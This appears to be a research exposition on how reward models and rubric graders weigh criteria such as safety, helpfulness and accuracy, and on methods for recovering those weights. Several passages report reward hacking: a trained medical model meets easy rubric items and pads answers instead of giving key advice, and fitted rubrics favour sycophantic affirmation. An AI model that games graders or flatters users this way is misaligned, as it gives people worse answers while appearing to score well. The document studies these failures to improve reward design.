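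OpenAI used a rule of this kind to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get a score between 0 and 1. Raising safety from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds 0.45 to the reward if helpfulness is 0.9, but only 0.1 if helpfulness is 0.2.

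Only a safety score of 0 is a veto under this rule. A borderline response with a safety score of 0.9 and perfect helpfulness earns 0.9, which beats a fully compliant response with a helpfulness of 0.8. The rule also has constant weights on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Doubling the helpfulness score always offsets halving the safety score. Fitting the logarithms of the scores would therefore give equal weights, provided that no score was 0.

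Other designs use strict pass-or-fail conditions. *CARE* (2026) adds constraints against reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted) and multiplies a response's weighted rubric score by 0 if the response violates any of them. In *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for training safer agents, a response that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score on only one dimension of the rubric, so good scores on other dimensions can partly offset it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge in training earns extra reward for a sound critique only if it also picks the right response.

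### When criteria make up for one another

Designers use vetoes to stop a model from making up for missing key advice by meeting easier criteria, as the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. When the reward is a weighted sum, meeting either of two equally weighted criteria adds the same amount, even if one requires clinical reasoning and the other only a reminder to drink water, which is far easier for the model to give.

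The researchers checked this incentive before training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first, conjunctive grouping, keeps the wording of the criteria but gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. The second, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause that voids the group's credit if the response does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

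| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Conjunctive grouping | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed each reward by about 1 point, so the weighted sum's penalty for deleting the key advice was too small to distinguish from judge noise.

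Grouping criteria changes the incentive because the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether the others are met. Suppose a group has three criteria with weights of 0.1 each, in a rubric whose weights add up to 1. A model meets the criterion for recommending emergency care 20% of the time and each of the two easier criteria 90% of the time. If the reward is a weighted sum, raising any one rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If the group earns its combined weight of 0.3 only when the model meets all three criteria, and the model meets each one independently, the same improvement adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.024 for emergency care and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005 for an easier criterion.

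The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward. The table shows average scores from three training runs. A separate LLM judge gave the scores in both columns.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' criteria | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
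| Conjunctive grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Changing how the criteria were combined helped but changing the weights didn't, so an audit that compared only the rubric's weights with its designers' priorities would have missed this fault. Partial credit for each group and a single rating for the whole rubric worked about as well as a strict all-or-nothing rule, so the results don't show that the strict rule is necessary. In all the better versions, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself.

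None of the alternatives returned the model to its original score on the physicians' criteria. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so adding material can still raise the total. After training with it, the model's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before. Compensation isn't always harmful. On writing tasks, the model trained with a weighted sum improved by 16 points on the equivalent measure.

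*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a related problem, where one criterion makes sense only if the response meets another. For example, a response shouldn't earn much for explaining a wrong diagnosis. The method represents these dependencies as a graph and uses it to adjust the criterion scores before adding them up.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A grader can also weigh the same criteria differently for different prompts. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed a reward model, ArmoRM, to do this. They argued that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily elicit a dangerous answer, but less when someone wants help with mathematics.

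ArmoRM first predicts a response's scores on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small neural network called the gate then takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The overall score is the weighted sum of the 19 scores. The researchers trained the gate on human and AI preferences with the Bradley–Terry model while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

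Even in this design, the gate's weights don't fully describe the trade-offs. Most of the objectives were strongly correlated with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted objective had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Verbosity can therefore lower the overall score, even though the gate never outputs a negative weight.

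ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. The gate may not account for the whole gap, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings on the 19 objectives.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, warns that using a single direction to represent ArmoRM's overall preference would be misleading, because the gate changes that direction from prompt to prompt. As a convenient approximation for aggregate analyses, the library uses the plain average of the 19 objectives, though the gate might not weight them equally for any prompt.

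Weights can depend on the prompt even without a gate. Fan and colleagues calculate a judge's reward gains separately for each prompt's group of responses, so a criterion's effective weight can change between prompts.

Investigators can look for such changes by fitting the weights separately for each type of prompt, or by adding interaction terms to one regression. Suppose m is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for personal ones. For overall scores, the model might be

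R = b + cm + (0.5 + 0.7m) × accuracy + (0.6 − 0.3m) × warmth

The interaction terms are 0.7m and −0.3m. On personal prompts, the weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.6 for warmth, so 0.83 points of warmth make up for one lost point of accuracy. On medical prompts, the weights are 1.2 and 0.3, so it takes 4 points of warmth.

If the investigator leaves out the interactions and the two types are equally common, the fitted weights are 0.85 and 0.45, for a rate of 1.9. If 90% of the prompts are personal, both weights are 0.57 and the rate is 1. These figures assume that the criteria vary equally in both types and that each type has its own constant. Neither pooled rate applies to any prompt. If the data are choices between two responses, the term cm cancels, but the interactions remain because they multiply differences between the responses.

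*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used pooled and separate estimates to study which numbers, names and cities language models prefer. A logistic regression gave one coefficient for each preference, such as favouring the item presented first. Win rates for individual prompts showed that a prompt's wording could activate or suppress a preference.

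Separate fits are less reliable because each uses less data. Cao and colleagues' weights for single datasets were much less repeatable than their pooled weights, so two datasets can appear to have different weights by chance. When the data are choices, raw coefficients also depend on the grader's consistency, so investigators should compare trade-off rates instead.

### Raters who disagree

Most preference datasets combine choices from many people with different priorities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

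They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters value this information at −1 and the other 20% value it at +10. The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so the information is worth including.

The raters then choose between responses that differ only in whether they mention the grant. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the high-income raters choose the response that mentions it 27% of the time, and the low-income raters almost always do. Overall, the response that mentions the grant wins about 42% of comparisons, which gives a fitted weight of ln(0.415/0.585) = −0.34. No rater has that weight, and its sign is the opposite of the raters' average weight.

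Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what preference learning does with such data in general. They define an option's Borda count, after a well-known voting rule, as its average chance of being preferred to the available options. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda counts. When the model fits best, each option's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its observed wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so the option with more observed wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. (A penalty on large scores doesn't change the ranking.)

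The paper's own example has three options and shows how this ranking can differ from the average of the raters' utilities, meaning how much each rater values an option:

| Option | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The Borda counts include each option's comparison with itself as half a win. Option A has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. Yet the model puts B first, because B beats C 90% of the time. The Borda count depends only on how each rater orders the options, so A's 10 counts no more than a 4 would. Ranking this way can neglect people with much at stake, as in the grant example, though Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the most extreme preferences could also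 be dangerous.

The two rankings agree if each rater's departures from the average are random, independent, and distributed the same way for every option (with a mild condition on the distribution). They can differ when raters disagree more about some options than others.

A different learning algorithm can't always recover the average either. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, while option B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. B is better on average by 1. If B were worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, it would be worse on average by 1. If every rater always picks the option they value more, half pick A and half pick B in both cases, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases.

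The theorem covers a model that can give each option any score, but a weighted sum of a few criteria may be unable to reproduce the Borda ranking. In that case, weights fitted to the judgments of a mixed group of raters only approximate the Borda ranking, which may already differ from the ranking by the raters' average utility.

### What an investigator can still report

Investigators can still report a local trade-off rate, which applies near one particular response. It is the effect on the overall score of a small change in one criterion, divided by the effect of an equally small change in the other. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, the local rate between safety and helpfulness is

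(effect of safety) / (effect of helpfulness) = helpfulness / safety

For a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.8, the local rate is 0.8. At that rate, offsetting a loss of 0.1 points of safety takes about 0.08 points of helpfulness, and the exact figure is 0.089. For a loss of 0.5, the same rate gives 0.4 points, but the exact figure is 0.8, which would require an impossible helpfulness of 1.6 on this scale. Anyone reporting a local rate should therefore state where they measured it and how large a change it covers.

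For a veto, investigators should report the condition that triggers it and the trade-off rates among responses that pass. They can also give separate weights for each domain or group of raters. *RUBAS*, for example, uses fixed weights within each type of training example but allows them to differ between types.

When nobody knows which rater or type of prompt belongs to which group, a mixture model can estimate the groups from the choices. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, each representing a group of raters, and lets the share given to each group depend on the prompt. (The next section covers a method that estimates weights for individual annotators.)

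An investigator can test whether constant weights are adequate by adding interaction and squared terms and checking whether predictions improve on new data. Squared terms can reveal that a grader gives the highest scores to a middle value. For example, if a grader scores answers of about 300 words highest and the lengths are spread evenly around 300, a model without a squared term will give length a weight near zero. The investigator can also fit a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, to the same criterion scores. If it predicts much better, the weighted sum does not fully capture how the criteria combine.

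Average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group, so the investigator should also check errors group by group. In the veto example with ordinary requests, the fitted rule's typical error is 0.2 points for safe responses and 1.8 for unsafe ones. Refitting on a different mix of responses is also useful, because a grader with constant weights should produce similar fitted weights both times.

Disagreement between raters needs its own test. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They then calculated the share of the total variation that came from differences between responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For one version of their model, the share from differences between responses was 0.89 when all the labels were about helpfulness, 0.77 when all were about harmlessness, and 0.53 when the two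 were mixed.

The researchers had made this mixture unusually hard to separate by objective. In the original dataset, most harmlessness labels were for prompts designed to elicit harm, so reward models could infer from the prompt which objective applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the other objective. The test detected this mixture. In ordinary data, however, the prompt may already reveal part of the context, and a model with prompt-dependent weights could use that information.

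### Is a simple weighted sum still useful?

A weighted sum often predicts well despite these problems. The one Sharma and colleagues fitted, for example, nearly matched a large reward model. Weighted sums also need far less data than the alternatives. Letting every pair of Cao and colleagues' 87 attributes interact would add 3,741 coefficients to estimate.

There is also evidence that a short list of criteria can cover a wide range of topics. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people examined pairs of chatbot responses and suggested why someone else had preferred one of them. They chose "other" instead of one of the 21 listed categories only 8.35% of the time, and the same categories were useful in every topic. This supports using a common list of criteria, but the weights could still differ between topics.

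A weighted sum is therefore a reasonable first description of a grader's average behavior, provided the investigator says which prompts, responses and raters the average covers. It is much weaker evidence about rare cases. The rule the designers care about most may be a veto that affects only a few responses in the data and barely changes the fit.

Using the grader's scores for training increases the risk, because training changes the mix of responses. If a developer replaced the veto grader with the rule fitted to ordinary requests, an unsafe response could earn a positive reward if its quality was above 6. Such responses may be rare at first, but training would make them more common wherever they outscored the safe alternatives.

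## How can weights be recovered when the criteria are not known in advance?

A regression can only estimate weights for the criteria the investigator lists. If a grader rewards something else, its effect ends up in the error term or in the weights of listed criteria that correlate with it. Suppose a reward model gives accuracy and a confident tone weights of 0.5 each, and the two criteria each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each other. An investigator who lists only accuracy would estimate its weight as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The fit would explain 80% of the variance in scores and replicate well on new data, so the investigator couldn't tell from it that a confident tone also matters.

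Researchers have developed methods that find the criteria by analysing either the preference data or a trained reward model. The two approaches can give different results, because a reward model's scores may reflect priorities that are absent from its training data.

### Finding the differences between responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called WIMHF. It first converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result contains information about how the two texts differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

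A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, converts this difference into features. It computes 32 feature values for each pair, sets all but about four to zero, and approximates the original numbers from the rest. Keeping so few values encourages each feature to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if Response A has more of the feature and negative if Response B does.

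GPT-5, a language model, then names each feature by examining five pairs with very high values and describing what separates the responses. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a smaller model reads 300 new pairs and decides which response in each pair fits the description better. The correlation between these decisions and the feature's values is called the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

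The method uses preference labels only in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature that predicts the choice from the feature's value and the difference in word count. Including length prevents a feature from looking important just because it makes responses longer. Movva and colleagues also report the change in win rate, which is how much a response's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than a rival of the same length.

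These regressions hold length constant but not the other features. If responses with headings also tend to be more direct, the coefficient for headings includes part of the effect of directness. The ratio of two coefficients is therefore not a trade-off rate. Estimating a trade-off rate would require a regression that includes both features.

### What annotators could prefer and what they did prefer

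WIMHF finds features without using the labels, so it can separate a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that differ within pairs, which means the choices could reveal a preference about them. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the choices.

How the responses were written largely determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone, and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. Developers can check how responses differ before paying anyone to label the pairs.

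Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some of the preferences expressed in five of them. LMArena collects votes from users of a public website, HH-RLHF contains comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data use upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
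| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
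| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

Sustainability has one of the largest effects, although few investigators would have put it on a list of criteria. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation for the effect, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these data could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

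The researchers compared datasets directly by having a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Some preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes, for example, raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, so developers who mix such datasets are training on conflicting priorities.

WIMHF provides little information about accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. To measure how much style offsets an error when a grader scores answers, an investigator needs accuracy scores from another source.

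### Using the discovered features

In the LMArena data, pairs with large values of the refusal feature usually had one response that refused a toxic request and one that complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues therefore reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values and trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for random guessing. Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the original model's margin of error.

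This is good evidence that the feature picks out labels that make a reward model unsafe. It doesn't show how much weight refusals should have, and the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

People can also weight the same features differently. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so the researchers fitted a model in which each annotator's coefficient for a feature comes from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean is the average preference, and its standard deviation measures how much people disagree. For writing in paragraphs instead of lists, the mean was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice as large as for any other feature. The average annotator prefers lists, but under the fitted model an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs.

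They then estimated a separate coefficient for each frequent annotator, using the average as a prior so that a few choices couldn't change the estimate much. With 16 conversations per person, adjusting only the paragraph feature improved AUC (the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss) by 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalise formatting without personalising political content. Community Alignment has too few labels per person to estimate many individual weights at once.

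### Distilling a reward model into a rubric

WIMHF describes the preferences in a dataset. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studies trained reward models instead. It introduces ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that leads an LLM judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics, and its next prompt includes a review of earlier attempts. The cycle repeats for up to 1,000 steps.

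ARGO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two preference probabilities, which is zero when they match. If the reward model gives a response a 55% chance of winning and the judge gives it 45%, the divergence is 0.02. If they give it 90% and 10%, the divergence is 1.76. The search therefore concentrates on the reward model's confident preferences.

Sodhi and colleagues measured fidelity as how often the judge picked the same response as the reward model on new pairs. For a reward model trained on the preferences of a general population similar to ChatGPT users, the rubrics reached about 76%, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original labels. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those labels. One would also expect rubrics trained to match a reward model to agree with it more often than rubrics trained to match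 people.

About a quarter of the reward model's choices remain unexplained. The rubric also doesn't account for all of the 76% agreement, because a capable judge would agree with a reward model on many pairs without a rubric.

The rubrics for this population put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy. One described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." The rubrics also favoured responses that accepted the user's premise and confidently affirmed it, which could encourage sycophancy. Rubrics for a group of experts who knew OpenAI's policies favoured direct answers, factual discipline and short refusals. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the difference between their rubrics.

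In another test, ARGO studied a reward model that compared web pages. Its rubrics emphasised content, layout and typography over whether a page worked, and the reward model preferred one attractive page even though its buttons were broken.

For the experts' reward model, the rubrics changed form as they became more faithful. Early rubrics used caps, such as limiting the overall score to 3 for a safety violation. Later ones used numerical weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The most faithful rubrics, from the last 400 steps, dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

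This is inconvenient for anyone who wants trade-off rates. The judge may not have followed even the stated weights of 30% and 20%. Without stated weights, the trade-offs depend on the judge, so another judge might need a different rubric to reproduce the same choices.

ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse if priorities vary by task. Sodhi and colleagues don't yet know whether training on a rubric with an unwanted criterion removed would reliably remove the behaviour.

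### Extracting principles from preference pairs

Other methods derive criteria directly from labelled pairs, without a reward model or autoencoder. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) looks for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reconstruct the original choices. A language model proposes principles that could explain the preferences. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and filters these by how well they perform in tests. It scores the constitution by the percentage of choices that a language model reproduces when following it.

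Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, check each proposal earlier. In their method, known as Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria for one pair and tests whether a judge using them picks the preferred response. If not, the model revises them, up to ten times. The method then selects a varied subset by maximising the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

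E contains the embeddings of n criteria, and ε is set to 0.5. If the embeddings have length 1, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. With more criteria, a copy can lower the rate, so the rate can be used to decide when to stop the algorithm.

The method stopped after 70 preference pairs with about 60 criteria, which it then organised under five headings. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the coding rate measures how varied the criteria's wording is, not how many qualities people care about.

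They also propose three measures for each criterion. Coverage is the share of pairs on which it favours one response, and precision is how often that response is the correct one. Contribution is the accuracy the full rubric loses when the criterion is removed. None of these is a trade-off rate. Contribution can also be misleading when criteria overlap, since removing either of two duplicates may not reduce accuracy even if the quality they describe is essential.

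### Building the features into the reward model

All of these methods describe a grader from the outside. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal state halfway through a language model, discarded the later layers, and used the strengths of its features to compute this sum. Most of these strengths are zero for any given response. The model learns the weights from ordinary preference data. Afterwards, GPT-4o examines the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. For example, a feature described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088.

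As with any weights, comparing these two requires knowing the scales of the features they multiply.

To test whether editing a weight could change the model's priorities, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Rewards for safe responses to safety questions rose, while other rewards barely changed. Because the rule is linear, the edit can affect only responses that activate the feature, so the result shows that the feature activates mostly on the intended responses.

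This transparency didn't reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 with a random layer of the same size in place of the pretrained autoencoder. But a developer has to build a reward model this way from the start, so SARM's weights don't explain an existing one.

### Priorities inherited from the base model

Another way to study an existing reward model is to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to a prompt. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3. Sorting the scores shows which responses each model rewards most and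 least, without anyone having to choose which responses to test.

Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how their rankings differed.

To find the source of such value biases, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, expanded the test to 54 prompts and used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success," or communion, such as "friends." Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

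The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models, and even before instruction tuning. To compare two language models, the researchers used this score for each token:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities the two models assign to the token. The first factor keeps very unlikely tokens from dominating. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the difference in logarithms is 1.4 and the score is 0.35. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the difference is 6.9, but the score is only 0.000003. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama.

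Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. In exploratory tests with a third base model, Qwen, that many pairs didn't close Qwen's gap with either of the other two.

Analysing only the preference data would miss these inherited priorities. But token scoring gives only the order of a model's preferences. It can show that a model ranks "Freedom" above "Love" as a one-word answer, but not how much accuracy the model would give up for a response that encourages independence. Movva and colleagues also question whether the results extend to realistic prompts. The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer responses produced by an optimisation method, though these weren't ordinary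 conversations either.

### Weights, lists and orders

The methods produce different kinds of output, and only some include a number that could serve as a weight.

| Method | What it analyses | Output | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Preference data | Described features | Effect of each feature on choices at equal length |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Preference data | List of principles | No weights |
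| Auto-Rubric | Preference data | Grouped criteria | Coverage, precision and contribution to accuracy |
| ARGO | Trained reward model | Written rubric | Stated weights in some rubrics, mostly absent from the most faithful |
| SARM | Its own reward model | Described features | Weights the model actually uses, in units of feature strength |
| Token scoring | Trained reward model | Ordered list of tokens | Scores for very short responses |

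To estimate trade-off rates, an investigator can treat any of these outputs as a list of candidate criteria, score responses on them, and fit a joint regression. The regression should use new data, because a feature chosen for predicting one set of choices well will usually look stronger on that set than on another.

### What a good fit shows

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same data, across five datasets. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from those labels.

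Even a complete account of the choices wouldn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Suppose a grader's score is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness. An investigator could instead use "overall substance" (accuracy plus completeness) and "accuracy over coverage" (accuracy minus completeness). The same score is then

0.45 × substance + 0.15 × accuracy over coverage

Both lists of criteria predict every score perfectly. This is a broader problem than several sets of weights fitting one list, because the criteria also differ. A sparse autoencoder picks one description by keeping the number of active features small, which makes the result easier to read but isn't based on how the grader makes its decisions.

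The number of criteria also depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chooses. On Community Alignment, increasing the size from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72. Larger autoencoders didn't predict preferences any better across the seven datasets.

Written rubrics show a similar pattern. Xie and colleagues gave three judges rubrics from different methods and datasets and measured their average accuracy on four benchmarks.

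| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 82.47 | 86.33 |
| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | 84.45 | 83.54 | 87.75 |
| Xie and colleagues, from human labels | 84.60 | 86.26 | 88.85 |
| Xie and colleagues, from AI labels | 84.42 | 85.09 | 88.04 |

With Qwen3-8B, the three rubrics differ by less than 0.2 points, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one account of a good response over another. The differences are greater with the larger Qwen judge. In every column, the judge reaches most of its accuracy without a rubric. On one benchmark, 70 preference pairs were enough to beat a reward model trained on 26 million, but the judge was already good at recognising good responses before it was given those pairs.

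Another way to compare methods is to count how many of their criteria predict preferences. Movva and colleagues took ten features from WIMHF and ten principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* for each of five datasets. When they fitted each method separately, 43 of 50 WIMHF features significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of 50 principles. When they fitted both together, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each list contained information the other lacked. The principles missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses, but they tended to capture broader qualities, such as creativity and clarity.

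### Checking the descriptions

A discovered feature is a pattern of numbers, and its description is a language model's guess about what the pattern means. The weight belongs to the pattern, so if the guess is wrong, an accurate weight can be attached to the wrong quality.

WIMHF's fidelity test filters out descriptions that don't fit their features at all. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, which accounts for 3% of the variation in the feature. The average fidelity across all features was 0.33. Some shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable, because the judging model records only which response fits the description better, while the feature also measures by how much.

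Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and their explanations provide a more independent check because WIMHF never used them. Across 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, as judged by a language model. But 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. This means many feature descriptions are broad enough to match by chance.

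Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 WIMHF features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. They judged whether each description was clear and worth investigating, which doesn't establish that it was correct.

The examples published for SARM show why someone should read the text behind a feature's description. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations and reported no clear deviations from that theme, yet one of the feature's three examples is a polite invitation to ask more questions. The feature may respond partly to courteous endings, in which case its positive weight would reward a stock phrase as well as ethical care.

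ARGO's fidelity measure has a different weakness. It tests the rubric as a whole, so a rubric can score well even if one of its criteria misdescribes the reward model. Removing criteria one at a time would show which ones the judge needs to reproduce the reward model's choices, though when criteria overlap, the remaining ones could again hide the effect of removing one.

To check any of these methods, researchers can have people label new pairs using only the written description, then test whether those labels predict the grader's choices as the original feature did. If they don't, the description has missed what the grader responds to. If they do, the described quality may still only be correlated with the real cause, and telling the two apart requires changing that quality in the response.

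## Does changing a criterion change the score as its weight predicts?

A fitted weight comes from comparing existing responses, and it shows how much higher a grader scores those with more of some quality. This can differ from the quality's causal effect, which is how much the score would rise if someone added the quality to a response and changed nothing else. Developers need causal effects to predict what training will do, because training changes the responses. For example, a language model can learn to pad its answers if padding raises their reward.

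### When a weight includes another criterion's effect

In the previous section's example, accuracy received extra weight because the investigator didn't list a confident tone. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose a reward model's scores depend on length and depth:

R = 0.1 × length + 0.5 × depth

In the data, each extra unit of length brings 0.6 units of depth on average, because writers who say more usually explain more. An investigator who measures only length is fitting a line to

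R = 0.1 × length + 0.5 × (0.6 × length + u) = 0.4 × length + 0.5u

where u is the part of depth that length doesn't predict. The regression gives length a weight of 0.4, four times its true weight. The extra 0.3 is the omitted criterion's weight (0.5) times the amount by which that criterion rises with each unit of the listed one (0.6). This bias can hide a penalty. If the true weight of length were −0.1, the regression would still give +0.2.

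Whether the weight of 0.4 predicts the result of an edit depends on the edit:

| Edit | Change in length | Change in depth | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the answer with repetition | +1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Lengthen it as these writers usually do | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Replace filler with explanation | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

Including depth in the regression would fix this example. But even a list of 87 attributes, like the one Cao and colleagues used, can omit something a grader rewards, and adding correlated criteria makes each weight less precise. The alternative is to edit responses and see how the scores change.

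### Rewriting a response and rewriting it back

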